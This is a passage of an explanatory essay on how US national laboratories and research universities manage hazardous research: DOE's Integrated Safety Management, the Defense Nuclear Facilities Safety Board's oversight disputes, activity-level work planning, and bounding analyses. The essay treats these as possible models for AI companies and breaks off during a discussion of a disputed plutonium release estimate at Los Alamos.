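# Safety management in national laboratories and research universities as a model for AI labs

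## Hazardous research and who is responsible for it

Safety management is how an organisation decides which dangerous work may go ahead, on what conditions, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Many of its methods come from factories, power plants and chemical works, where people repeat the same tasks. National laboratories and research universities have had to adapt those methods to experiments that nobody has done before, such as those involving an untried reaction or an altered virus. Their experience is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that train the largest AI models also cannot predict exactly what their work will produce.

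### Research and production

American workplace law distinguishes research from production. The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has a separate rule for laboratories that handle hazardous chemicals. The rule defines a laboratory as a workplace that uses fairly small quantities of such chemicals on a "non-production basis". OSHA's *Hospitals eTool*, a guide for hospital employers, adds that the staff must use more than one chemical or procedure, and that the work must not be part of a production process or simulate one. In letters to employers, OSHA has said that the rule covers non-routine tests unconnected with production but not routine tests that support production. The distinction therefore depends on the task rather than the building, and one site can do both kinds of work. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for example,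 studies plutonium and also makes plutonium parts for weapons.

OSHA requires a laboratory's employer to write its own safety plan in place of most of the detailed rules for single substances that apply to factories. It does this because laboratory work changes more often. A hazard analysis is the step before work starts in which people ask what could cause harm, how badly, and what would prevent it. In a factory, the analysis can stay valid for years because the task stays the same, but a research group may change its task every week. If a reaction yields nothing on Monday, the group may try more heat or a different reagent on Tuesday, and Monday's analysis no longer describes the work. A procedure that no one has run also has no accident record to consult, and its outcome is unknown.

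The scientist who designed a laboratory experiment usually understands best what might go wrong, whereas a factory's engineers and safety staff can learn its hazards about as well as its operators do. But the scientist also wants to run the experiment. An outside reviewer can correct for this enthusiasm but has to get most of the facts from the scientist. Over the decades, laboratories have developed much of their safety management in an attempt to use the scientist's knowledge without leaving the decision to the scientist alone.

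### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a flask of solvent, a charged capacitor or a culture of a pathogen. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A drum of petrol is the same hazard wherever it is kept, but it poses a much greater risk beside a welder than in a locked steel store. When people can estimate both likelihood and severity, they often multiply them, so that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that injures ten people counts the same as a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that injures one. In research, the estimate of likelihood is often little better than a guess.

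A control is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe. Safety professionals prefer controls that depend less on somebody doing the right thing every time. Their first choice is to remove the hazard or replace it with a lesser one, and their second is to engineer a barrier between the hazard and people. Administrative controls, meaning rules, training and limits on who does what, come third, and protective clothing comes last.

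A chemist may need tetrahydrofuran, a common flammable solvent, with no trace of water in it. The old method is to boil it over sodium metal, which reacts with the water. This puts a litre or more of hot flammable liquid above a metal that can burst into flame when wet, often directly under a water-cooled glass condenser. The chemist can remove the hot sodium by buying the solvent dry or by passing it through a column of drying agent at room temperature. If the still has to stay, the lab can use engineering controls, such as a fume hood, an air-cooled condenser and a heater that cuts out when it gets too hot. It can also use administrative controls, such as limiting the volume and banning anyone from leaving the still unattended. A flame-resistant coat and goggles don't prevent a fire, but they may make the chemist's injuries less severe.

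### The national laboratory: owner and contractor

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to the design of nuclear weapons. According to DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, they exist to do research that does not suit universities or private firms because of its scope, equipment or mix of disciplines. DOE's own employees run one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and contractors run the other 16. The laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021), lists Princeton University as the operator of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and companies set up for the purpose at the weapons laboratories, including Triad National Security at Los Alamos. Such sites are called "government-owned, contractor-operated" (GOCO), a term that the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*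 (2020) applies to the whole class of federal research centres to which these 16 belong.

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The army needed scientists and industrial managers it could not easily have hired as civil servants, and in 1946 Congress extended the model into peacetime. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over safety, security and spending, while the management and operating contractor runs the laboratory day to day. These are long relationships. Brookhaven's 2015 contract gave its operator five years and the chance to earn up to fifteen more, and Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962.

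DOE also carries the largest financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 nuclear liability law, it indemnifies its contractors, so the government pays the public's claims after a nuclear accident, up to a ceiling. A contractor mainly risks losing its fee, its contract and its reputation.

The Department of Energy (DOE) largely regulates itself. Environmental agencies regulate waste and emissions, but DOE writes most of the other safety rules, inspects for compliance and can fine contractors that break them. Berkeley Lab's guidance for division directors calls the department "both landlord and regulator" and warns that requirements can come from many sources with no clear owner. The arrangement has the advantage that DOE knows the work and can write safety requirements into the contract that pays for it, but DOE also has an interest in the results of the research it regulates.

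Inside the laboratory, the managers who direct the work are responsible for its safety, while safety staff advise or inspect. The Department of Energy's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) makes this chain of line managers "directly responsible" for protecting workers, the public and the environment. Integrated Safety Management is DOE's system for building safety into all work, through a cycle that runs from defining the job to learning from it. At Berkeley, the chain starts with an activity lead. The laboratory must name one for every piece of work, and that person must have the technical expertise, time and authority to oversee it. A safety officer may tell the activity lead that a plan is poor, but the lead remains responsible for it. DOE designed the system this way because managers who can hand safety to another department tend to stop thinking about it.

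### What the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can and cannot do

*The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Arms Control Association, reports that the government kept outside inspectors away from its weapons plants during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers, neighbours and the land around the plants suffered serious harm. In 1988, after revelations about conditions at the plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a body of five experts inside the executive branch but outside DOE. The Board covers only DOE's defence nuclear facilities, not the accelerators at the science laboratories.

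The U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* gives the Board broad powers to gather information. The Board reviews DOE's safety standards and how sites apply them, investigates events and practices that may endanger health, holds hearings, and can subpoena witnesses and documents. It also reviews the design of each new facility before construction begins, but the law bars this review from delaying or preventing construction by the Secretary of Energy.

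The Board's main instrument is the formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code's section *Board recommendations*, the Secretary receives a draft at least 30 days ahead and may comment on it. After the Board publishes the final text, the Secretary has 45 days to respond and may reject it, according to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*. Either way, the response goes on the public record, and acceptance commits DOE to an implementation plan, according to DNFSB's *Board Tools*.

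The tritium plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina, is a fair test of how much such advice achieves. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board made a recommendation on the plant's safety in 2019, and DOE rejected it. In 2023 the Board asked instead for a yearly report on what DOE was doing to protect nearby workers in a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake. DOE did not send the report due on 4 April 2026 and gave no reason, as DNFSB (2026) complained in a letter to the Secretary at the end of that month.

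The missing report is part of a larger dispute over access. By law the Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. In July 2025 the Board told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025). On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials sent the department's field managers a memorandum that described the Board as an advisory agency without enforcement powers. They told managers not to share draft standards or deliberative material with the Board, and to refer any request that might exceed its authority to headquarters before answering. DOE explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026, some of them before the memorandum, according to the Board's July report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026). Because it lacked documents, the Board could not complete a review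 of the electrical testers that protect weapons from stray current at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

The officials were right that the Board cannot give orders, but the dispute is over who decides what it needs to see. They held that DOE may refuse access to anything outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Board answered that the statute leaves that judgement to the Board, and that the Secretary may deny access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. DOE had taken a similar position in a 2018 order, and Congress responded by narrowing the Secretary's discretion. Congress also barred the Board from publishing deliberative material, which would make little sense if the Board were not entitled to see any. The Board's reading seems closer to the wording of the statute, but DOE has still not provided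 the documents.

The Board needs three members for a quorum under the U.S. Code's subchapter *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. By November 2025 it had only one, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025), and she was still the only member the following July. Without a quorum the Board cannot issue formal recommendations, according to a campaign site's post, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* notes that the Board has also stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it and DOE work out how to review documents for sensitive content. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that the Board still lacked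 full access to the Nevada nuclear site. Because the Board can only advise, it depends on seeing the work and telling the public about it, and in 2026 it became much less able to do either.

### The university: many hands and one professor

No single body funds and oversees a university laboratory the way DOE does Los Alamos. Federal agencies and foundations fund particular projects and attach conditions to the money. OSHA, or a state agency in its place, enforces workplace law against the university as an employer. However, federal OSHA has no authority over state employees, so in some states no outside inspector enforces the laboratory rule at a public university. The university's own safety office trains people, inspects rooms and removes waste. The principal investigator (PI), a scientist and usually a professor, leads the research group and is responsible for its work.

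A professor formally reports to a head of department and a dean, but they do not assign the professor's experiments and often could not follow them in detail. Tenure protects the professor's job, and a professor who leaves can often take the grants along, so administrators have some reason to avoid a dispute over protective equipment. The university has the employer's legal duty, but it hardly manages the person who knows the hazard and controls the daily work. The national laboratories' doctrine of line management tries to avoid this split.

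### The question for AI companies

AI companies also do exploratory research. A developer starting a large training run can predict some of the model's abilities but not all of them, and the engineers who best understand the model are often the ones who want to train and release it. The same companies also sell a service to very many customers, which looks more like production. Should an AI company manage safety like a research laboratory, or like a bank or utility?

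In a research laboratory, the people who plan the work analyse its hazards, agree limits with their managers and are responsible for what happens within those limits. Reviewers from outside the project check the more dangerous work before it starts.

A bank takes familiar kinds of risk every day in lending and trading, and can estimate them from long records of losses. It divides the work of managing these risks among the staff who run the business, a separate risk department and internal auditors, an arrangement known as the three lines model. Government supervisors examine the whole arrangement.

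A utility runs a plant of established design by written procedures, and its first duty is to maintain supply without an accident. A nuclear utility also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside regulator that can change the terms for the whole industry. In July 2026, McDermott reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the commission had proposed dropping a principle that had kept radiation exposure down for 50 years.

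## Integrated Safety Management at the Department of Energy

### How the system arose

Decades of secrecy and production pressure had left serious safety problems at the nuclear weapons plants. In 1989 James Watkins, a retired admiral who had just become Energy Secretary, began sending inspection groups known as Tiger Teams to the plants and laboratories. By 1992 they had recorded thousands of shortcomings. Inspections can identify existing problems, but they do little to change how people plan the next job, and accidents continued. The Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee had to halt operations in 1994. In January 1996 a labourer at Los Alamos drove a jackhammer into a live high-voltage cable and suffered a severe shock.

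Part of the problem was that Congress and DOE had written the safety rules piecemeal, some to protect workers and others to protect the public or the environment, and the sites had set up a separate programme to comply with each set. *Integrated Safety Management* (Matthews, 2006), a technical report by a member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, called the result partitioned and sometimes confusing. A supervisor could satisfy the radiation, fire and waste specialists in turn without anyone looking at the job as a whole.

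The Board started in March 1990 by asking DOE which standards applied at certain facilities, whether they were adequate and how far the sites followed them. DOE agreed that June but took until November 1994 to produce an acceptable plan. Meanwhile, DOE made contractors justify in writing every claim that a safety requirement did not apply to them. The Board later acknowledged reports that this had taken more effort than it was worth.

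On 11 October 1995 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board replaced this recommendation, and another from 1992 on how to run and restart facilities, with Recommendation 95-2, *Safety Management* (1995). The Board asked DOE to build safety controls into the planning of every major defence nuclear activity that involved hazardous materials. Contractors would draft safety plans for their own work, with more detail where the risk was higher, and DOE would approve them. The Board also wanted DOE to make compliance a term of the contract.

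DOE asked for more time and then, on 17 January 1996, accepted only part of the recommendation, according to the chronology in DOE's *Recommendation 95-2, Integrated Safety Management*. The two sides agreed on a plan by May, and DOE issued the policy that created Integrated Safety Management (ISM) on 15 October. DOE applied the policy to non-nuclear as well as nuclear hazards, which went further than the Board could have asked.

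A policy does not bind a contractor, so DOE also changed its procurement rules to require a clause called "Integration of environment, safety and health into work planning and execution" in the contract of every contractor-run laboratory. Under this clause, the contractor must describe its safety management system in writing, get DOE's approval and then follow the description. If the contractor causes an imminent danger, DOE's contracting officer can order it to stop work.

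### The five core functions

ISM organises work as a cycle of five steps, which DOE calls core functions. Suppose a physicist wants to align a powerful laser on a new optical bench. She and her manager first define the work by stating what she will do, what equipment she will use and who will help. The rest of the plan covers only this work, so if she later adds a second beam, she has to plan again.

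Next they analyse the hazards. A stray reflection could blind someone, the beam could start a fire, and the power supply may hold a lethal charge even after she unplugs it. They then develop controls, which might include an enclosure around the beam, a switch that turns the laser off when the door opens, and a rule that she must align the laser at low power. They also set the safety envelope, the stated limits within which she may vary the work without new approval.

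The fourth function is to perform the work within those controls. She checks that the door switch works before she starts, and she stops if the experiment needs more power than the envelope allows. The last function is feedback. She may find that people lift their safety goggles because they can't see the beam through them. If the group then installs a camera, the next person to use the bench can plan to use it from the start.

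DOE expects managers to go through the same cycle for a whole facility or laboratory, where defining the work means setting priorities and allocating money.

### The seven guiding principles

The functions cover what people do for each job, and the seven guiding principles cover what the organisation has to provide for the cycle to work. The first principle makes line managers directly responsible for safety. A DOE draft circulated by Carne (2005) in *Reinvigorating Integrated Safety Management (ISM)* traces this line of responsibility from the Secretary of Energy down to the front-line worker. The principle was a reaction to the separate compliance programmes, in which each specialist looked after one set of rules. It proved hard to apply because people did not agree on who the line managers were. Some of the people Matthews and his colleagues interviewed thought the term meant everyone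 above the operators, and others thought it meant whoever controlled the money.

The second principle is clear roles and responsibilities. DOE and its contractors must each put in writing who has authority over safety at every level. The Board had wanted clearer lines of responsibility because when one body owns a site and another runs it, each can easily assume the other is checking.

The third principle requires people, including the federal officials who approve a contractor's plans, to have the knowledge and experience their responsibilities call for. In 1995 the Board warned that DOE's offices might have too few qualified specialists to judge those plans. It told DOE to bring in outside help if necessary and to build up its own expertise.

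The fourth principle, balanced priorities, requires those who control budgets and schedules to give safety enough money and time alongside the mission, which the Cold War plants had often failed to do. Matthews objected to the common claim that safety comes first. He argued that productivity should come first because it is the reason the sites exist, and that good safety practice helps to achieve it. He cited gains in output at the Los Alamos plutonium facility after it adopted ISM, although that evidence came from the laboratory itself.

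Under the fifth principle, DOE and the contractor must evaluate the hazards and agree on a set of safety standards before work begins. The Board had been asking for this since 1990. The sixth requires planners to tailor the controls to each job, so contractors do not have to explain why each irrelevant rule does not apply.

The seventh principle is operations authorization. DOE and the contractor agree in advance on the conditions for starting and running an operation, and someone verifies that the people and equipment are ready. The Board raised the same issue in its 1992 recommendation because DOE was planning to restart plants that had long been idle.

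### One system for an office and a plutonium line

ISM can cover very different workplaces because everyone follows the same five steps, with more analysis and controls as the hazard increases. In Matthews's example, a site may rely on workers' training and experience for low-hazard work, such as moving office furniture. Medium-hazard work, which might include the laser bench, may need a standard procedure and a hazard analysis of the particular job.

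High-hazard work, such as handling plutonium, may require engineered barriers, practice on mock-ups and formal operating limits for the building. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, calculated that if an accident struck its plutonium facility and no safety system worked, the most exposed person off the site would receive a radiation dose of about 50 rem, twice DOE's guideline. At Pantex, staff typically spent two years planning a campaign to assemble or dismantle weapons.

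In the draft that Carne circulated, the amount of paperwork and the seniority of the approver also depend on the job's complexity and hazard. This saves time on simple jobs, but a job wrongly put in the low-hazard group gets light controls and a quick approval, and nobody may look at it again. Matthews found that staff were misusing screening tools in this way and relying too much on software to identify hazards. He thought stricter controls would have prevented some accidents, including one in which two researchers were injured while trying a new method of chemical synthesis. He wanted independent reviewers to check the grading, and he warned that tailoring controls does not mean relaxing them.

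### What DOE found after nine years

In 2000 DOE declared that all its sites had completed their initial work on ISM. But in 2004 the Board warned in Recommendation 2004-1 that DOE was weakening its oversight of high-hazard work. The Board drew on two recent failures elsewhere, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and the corrosion that staff had overlooked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. As part of its response, DOE promised to revitalise ISM.

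In August 2005 Carne, a DOE official, asked every programme and site office to name a senior "ISM champion". According to the draft he attached, use of the system was incomplete and inconsistent, and attention to it had generally waned. The weakest areas, which DOE had long known about, were planning and controlling work, learning from it, and the use of ISM by DOE's own offices. Offices with nuclear facilities had until March 2006 to describe in writing how they applied ISM, which DOE had required of its contractors for years. DOE also added four principles from research on organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents.

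DOE still held that ISM was fundamentally sound and that the problem was how people used it. But the Board's next report found that many of the people using it thought it was poorly designed for their work.

### The Board's report on seven weapons sites

For the 2006 report, Matthews and the Board's staff spent two days at each of seven weapons sites, where they typically interviewed five managers and watched three operations. The table gives their main findings and the number of accidents since 1990 serious enough for DOE to open one of its two highest grades of investigation.

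| Site | Main work | Serious accident investigations | Use of ISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Research and some manufacturing | 12 | Most researchers could identify hazards, but informal working persisted |
| Lawrence Livermore | Research | 4 | Safety still depended largely on individual experts |
| Sandia | Research and engineering | 1 | Experts mostly worked safely, but often without an approved process |
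| Nevada Test Site | Nuclear experiments | 4 | Strict work control, with roots in mining and underground tests |
| Pantex | Weapons assembly and dismantling | 1 | Staff followed procedures closely, but some could not identify the hazards |
| Savannah River tritium plant | Filling tritium containers | 1 | Managers were often on the floor, and workers understood the hazards |
| Y-12 | Uranium parts | 5 | Much improved, but staff still broke rules against accidental chain reactions too often |

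The team ranked the production plants well above the laboratories, and the Nevada site level with the plants. Matthews gave several reasons why the plants did better. They did less complex work, had more up-to-date safety documents and got on better with DOE's local offices. Industrial contractors with a long safety tradition had managed the plants, whereas the organisations that ran the laboratories came from a scientific culture that valued intellectual freedom.

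The ranking should be read with some caution because two days is a short visit and the criteria rewarded people for following procedures and directives, which suits a plant. Accident numbers are also inconclusive. Sandia, where ISM had not become established, had as few serious investigations as the Savannah River tritium plant, which Matthews thought was probably the best example of ISM in the weapons complex. The sites also differed in size and hazards.

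Even so, ISM is an awkward model for research. DOE meant it to be flexible enough for experiments, but it worked best where people repeated the same tasks. Most of the problems the team found were in individual jobs, particularly in research and other non-routine work. Some researchers were working outside their safety envelopes. Matthews blamed this partly on senior managers who did not understand the work, and partly on rewards for getting it done. Workers complained that people unfamiliar with their facilities had designed the process, and some said they would have done the same job in the same way five years earlier, without the paperwork.

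He also noticed that sites often held operators to account for their mistakes but had no process for doing the same with the people whose decisions had made those mistakes likely. These people might include a safety specialist who wrote a procedure that nobody could follow, or a programme manager who provided too little money to do the work safely.

Matthews wanted the people who do the hazardous work to develop the process themselves, with help from specialists, and he wanted managers to spend more time with them. His best evidence was a process for research at Savannah River, which he considered particularly effective because the researchers had developed it and ran it. That is only one case, but it suggests the laboratories' difficulties came at least partly from how they had introduced ISM. He could not say whether ISM had made the sites safer. Injury rates had fallen, but the number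 of serious accident investigations had not. The Board closed Recommendation 95-2 that November, after DOE had produced a new plan for Recommendation 2004-1.

### The 2024 comparison and the policy in 2026

The Department of Energy (2024) later compared ISM with 11 outside systems, including those of NASA, the Navy and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and two published standards that any employer can adopt. The reviewers recognised most of ISM's functions and principles in the other systems, but operations authorization was not obvious in any of the five federal agencies' systems.

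They also found nine topics that all five agencies covered but DOE's ISM policy and order did not, including communication, accident investigation and formal risk management. Some of these gaps matter little because DOE covers the topic elsewhere. For example, it has separate orders on accident investigation.

Other gaps are more serious. Four of the five agencies specify who may accept a risk, but ISM does not. A manager can therefore complete a hazard analysis and install every control, yet have no ISM rule for determining whether they may accept the remaining risk. ISM also sets no timetable for reviewing the system and does not explicitly require workers to take part in it. Its feedback step is meant to improve individual jobs, whereas all four international and regulatory bodies in the comparison also require feedback on the safety system itself. This may help explain why the weaknesses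 DOE listed in 2005 had lasted so long.

The study team had three full-time employees and finished in five months. It worked only from documents, so it could identify what DOE had left out of its directives but not whether the sites were doing it anyway. The team offered 18 options for change, such as naming who may accept risk and requiring independent audits of ISM.

DOE had put none of these into the ISM policy or order by early 2026. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026), a list from February, dates the current policy to January 2018 and the order to January 2017. DOE then rewrote many of its other directives in August. Berkeley Lab told staff in *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) that the changes did not weaken DOE's commitment to integrated safety management. The ISM order seems to be unchanged. Fermilab's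 *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the list of DOE directives that bind the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, still includes the 2017 version, although DOE replaced or removed many of the other directives on the list on 18 August. DOE also still uses the contract clause, which it cites in *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order issued that summer. There is no sign that DOE has changed the ISM policy in 2026, but it has changed many of the rules that laboratories use to carry it out.

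## Planning experiments whose outcome is unknown

A laboratory doesn't know the result of an experiment in advance, but it can limit what goes into the experiment, such as the materials, the energy and the people, and decide what must happen before the researchers go beyond those limits. DOE's laboratories make most of these decisions one task at a time, in a process called activity-level work planning and control.

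### Who writes the plan and who approves it

The Department of Energy (DOE) leaves the details of work planning largely to its contractors. In a November 2012 letter, DOE promised to write a handbook on the subject for contractors and a guide for the federal staff who check their work (Department of Energy, 2012). The handbook, *Activity-Level Work Planning and Control Implementation* (Department of Energy, 2014), describes ways to plan jobs at nuclear facilities, but contractors don't have to follow it.

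Berkeley Lab has no nuclear facilities and has written its own rules, which it last revised in October 2025. Each division names project leads, who divide their work into activities and appoint a lead for each. The activity lead writes the plan by describing the tasks and choosing the hazards from a database, which then lists the controls. Law or laboratory policy requires some controls, but the activity lead can switch off others that don't suit the work. The laboratory's safety division has already graded every hazard in the database, and the plan takes the grade of its worst hazard, according to Berkeley Lab.

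| Grade | Examples | Who must approve | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Common laboratory chemicals in a fume hood, machine tools | Activity lead and project lead | Every three years |
| 2, moderate | Corrosives and solvents, forklift driving | The same two, plus the division's safety coordinator if the division requires it | Every two years |
| 3, high | Toxic gas, live electrical exposure, high stored energy | Activity lead, project lead, safety coordinator and division director, after safety specialists have agreed | Every year |

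When the activity lead submits a plan, the software automatically records his or her approval. The same person may also be the project lead, so one scientist can write and approve a plan for low-hazard work, and in some divisions for moderate-hazard work, although the safety coordinator gets a notice. The fixed grades offer some protection because the scientist can't downgrade toxic gas to a moderate hazard, but they don't help if the scientist leaves a hazard off the list.

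Specialists review high-hazard plans much more closely and can edit them, ask for more information and inspect the room. The software also shows the activity lead the serious hazards that other groups have brought into the same room, so that the plan can account for them.

An approved plan does not authorize everyone in the group to do the work. The activity lead decides whether each person may work alone, only with someone else present, or only under supervision, and each worker has to accept the plan's conditions.

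The SLAC accelerator laboratory requires less paperwork for ordinary jobs. Under SLAC's *Work Planning and Control Procedure* (2025), a supervisor authorises a job after checking that the plan is sound and the workers are qualified. Someone must then release the job by confirming that it can go ahead in that place without endangering other people or disrupting their work. For medium-hazard work in the workers' usual area, the supervisor can both authorise and release the job, and doesn't have to write down routine hazards and controls. This saves time but leaves no written plan to compare with the work when it changes.

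### When a change needs a new review

Berkeley Lab does not allow workers to proceed if the tasks, hazards or controls differ from those in the plan. The activity lead must stop the work until the right people have approved a new version of the plan. Specialists and the division director review a major change to a high-hazard plan as they would a new plan. The yearly renewal is another chance to notice changes. *Renewing Risk level 3 Activities* (2025), a Berkeley Lab guide for activity leads, includes a step for deciding whether the activity has changed.

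The researcher at the bench is usually the first person to judge whether a change matters. Berkeley Lab's accelerator physics division acknowledges that pausing a fast experiment is hard, because there is little time for discussion and speaking up can be uncomfortable. It also warns that people may bypass a control that gets in the way of the experiment. In a Berkeley Lab note on safe experiments, the division recommends involving researchers in planning from the start so that the controls suit the work.

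In August 2025, DOE's local office and Berkeley Lab assessed how well this worked. Berkeley Lab's *Integrated Safety Management Assessment Coming in August* (2025) told researchers to expect four days of questions, including what they do if something isn't working and they need to try a different approach. Its *Joint DOE/LBNL ISM Assessment 2025* (2025) explains that the review focused on whether people stay within their controls. Afterwards, Berkeley Lab reported that its research groups were implementing integrated safety management (ISM) well and said it would plan improvements.

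This is mildly encouraging, but the laboratory helped assess itself and had given the groups a checklist to prepare for the visit. Questions are also better at showing whether researchers know the rule about changes than whether they follow it.

### Bounds, envelopes and steps

When researchers can't predict what will happen, they can often work out the worst that the energy or material in the room could do. This is called a bounding analysis. A capacitor that holds 500 joules can't release more than 500 joules, whatever goes wrong with the circuit. If the enclosure can contain that much energy, reviewers don't need to predict the fault accurately. Livermore's worst-case dose estimate for its plutonium facility used similar reasoning.

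A bound covers only the harms somebody has thought of. A chemist who limits the heat from a reaction may still release a toxic gas she didn't expect.

At an accelerator, the safety envelope turns this kind of analysis into operating limits. A beam's power is the energy of each particle multiplied by the current, so a proton beam of 1 billion electronvolts at 1 millionth of an ampere carries 1 kilowatt. If engineers have shown that the shielding would protect people in the next room even if this whole beam struck the wrong spot, the laboratory can adopt that energy and current as limits and require certain door switches and radiation monitors to be working whenever the beam is on. Within these limits, the physicists may change the target or the detector without new approval, even though they don't know what the particles will do when they hit the target.

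Berkeley also uses envelopes for whole buildings, because groups whose plans are each acceptable may together create too much risk. For example, a building that stores more of certain chemicals than the regulations specify needs its own authorisation. The safety analysis for a newly acquired building can go out of date, because the laboratory does not review it again once people have moved in. The laboratory relies on the plans for individual jobs and on monthly checks by its fire marshal to detect changes in how the building is used.

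Researchers can also work up to the full experiment in steps, starting with a small quantity or a weak beam and deciding beforehand which measurement would make them stop. The first step has to be small enough that a wrong prediction does little harm, and the measurement has to come while they can still act on it. The operators of a new accelerator, for instance, can measure the radiation outside the shielding at low power before they raise the power. Under SLAC's procedure, planners also look for steps that could cause serious harm if skipped or done out of order. Workers then learn at a briefing when they have to check the controls before continuing.

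Working in steps is less useful if the danger appears only at full scale. A small test can even be misleading, because a small flask loses heat faster than a large one and makes a reaction look milder than it is.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a chemist wants to run a new reaction in 1 kilogram of toluene, a solvent that boils at 111°C, using 0.4 moles of the main ingredient. She expects the flask to warm by about 25°C but isn't sure, so she calculates the most heat her ingredients could release in any reaction, including their own decomposition. She gets 300 kilojoules per mole, or 120 kilojoules in total.

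Warming a kilogram of toluene by 1°C takes about 1.7 kilojoules. Even if no heat escaped, the temperature would rise by about 71°C. A flask that started at 20°C would reach 91°C, and the toluene would not boil.

Her manager approves a safety envelope of 0.4 moles per kilogram of toluene, with a starting temperature of no more than 20°C. She will use 10 grams of toluene first, then 100 grams, then the full kilogram, always in the same proportions and in insulated vessels. If the temperature rises by more than 35°C at any stage, she will stop, because that would mean she has misunderstood the reaction.

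The first two runs warm by 24°C and 26°C but yield very little of the compound she wants. A colleague suggests replacing the toluene with tetrahydrofuran, which needs about as much heat to warm up. The worst case is still roughly 90°C, but tetrahydrofuran boils at 66°C, so in that case it would boil and could fill the fume hood with flammable vapour.

The chemist measured the 26°C rise in toluene, and tetrahydrofuran might speed up the reaction or take part in it, so she can't use that figure to show that the new solvent would stay well below its boiling point. The approved envelope covers only toluene, so she stops and revises the plan. After checking that the new solvent can't add to the heat, the reviewers agree to 0.2 moles per kilogram. This lowers the worst case to about 55°C, and she starts again with 10 grams.

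### Documented safety analyses and unreviewed safety questions

At a Department of Energy (DOE) nuclear facility, the contractor must describe the hazards, possible accidents and controls for the whole building in a documented safety analysis, which DOE must approve. DOE's standard for preparing these documents, *DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2014), covers the site, the building, the analysis of accidents and the choice of controls. It also covers accidents worse than those the building was designed to withstand. DOE's *Hazard and Accident Analysis Handbook* (2018) gave contractors further guidance on the analysis, but DOE had archived it by May 2026.

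To estimate how much radioactive material people outside a building could inhale, analysts start with the amount that an accident could reach. They multiply it by the share that the accident damages, the share of the damaged material that becomes airborne, the share of the airborne particles small enough to inhale, and the share of those that escapes the building. Errors in these shares also multiply, so if an analyst sets three of them at half their true value, the estimate will be one-eighth of what it should be.

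A contractor can't rewrite the whole analysis for every new valve or procedure, so staff first ask whether each change could make an accident in the analysis more likely or more harmful, create a different kind of accident, or reduce a margin of safety. If it could do any of these, the change involves an "unreviewed safety question", and the contractor needs DOE's approval before making it. An unreviewed safety question can also arise without any change, when someone discovers that the analysis may be wrong.

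The change may still be safe, since the test only determines whether the contractor may approve it alone. Under the same rule, the hypothetical chemist would have needed outside approval to change solvents, because her first analysis had ruled out boiling.

### When a change escapes review

In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository in New Mexico. The drum contained nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, so they need an absorbent that doesn't burn, such as a mineral cat litter. But a revised packing procedure called for an organic absorbent, and the packers used a litter made from wheat, so the drum held both a fuel and an oxidiser. The mixture slowly heated itself until the drum burst and released radioactive material, a little of which reached the surface. The repository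 stopped taking waste for about three years.

The change looked trivial because both kinds of litter soak up liquid. A reviewer who checked only whether the new absorbent would soak up the liquid had no reason to object. Someone could have prevented the accident by asking what else was in the drum and how the litter would react with it.

The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control* (2026) found the planning system at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory generally adequate, after assessors observed 86 work activities between February and April. However, SLAC lacked the systematic process its contract required for controlling changes to work documents. As a result, people had done work under documents whose current versions nobody had approved.

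In one case, four hazard analyses for construction jobs did not properly record that the work involved radiation. After a member of the radiation protection staff asked about this, a construction manager added a vague handwritten note about the hazard. The people who had approved the original analyses did not review the new version, so they had no chance to decide whether the controls were good enough for work with radiation. The assessors also found that some hazard analyses for parts of the site were more than ten years old, and that others covered areas SLAC had since repurposed or abandoned.

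### A disputed bound at Los Alamos

Even if a laboratory reviews every change properly, the original analysis may underestimate the worst case. In 2026 independent scientists argued that DOE had underestimated it for PF-4, the Los Alamos building where workers make plutonium bomb cores. In 2008 DOE had published a scenario in which fire engulfed all the plutonium in the building. It estimated that just over 1 kilogram would escape in a form that people could inhale, and that an average of nine people would eventually die of cancer.

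KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* reports that scientists led by the nuclear engineer Sébastien Philippe first reproduced DOE's method and got a similar average. They then modelled a release in each of the 8,760 hours of 2022, using the actual wind and rain.

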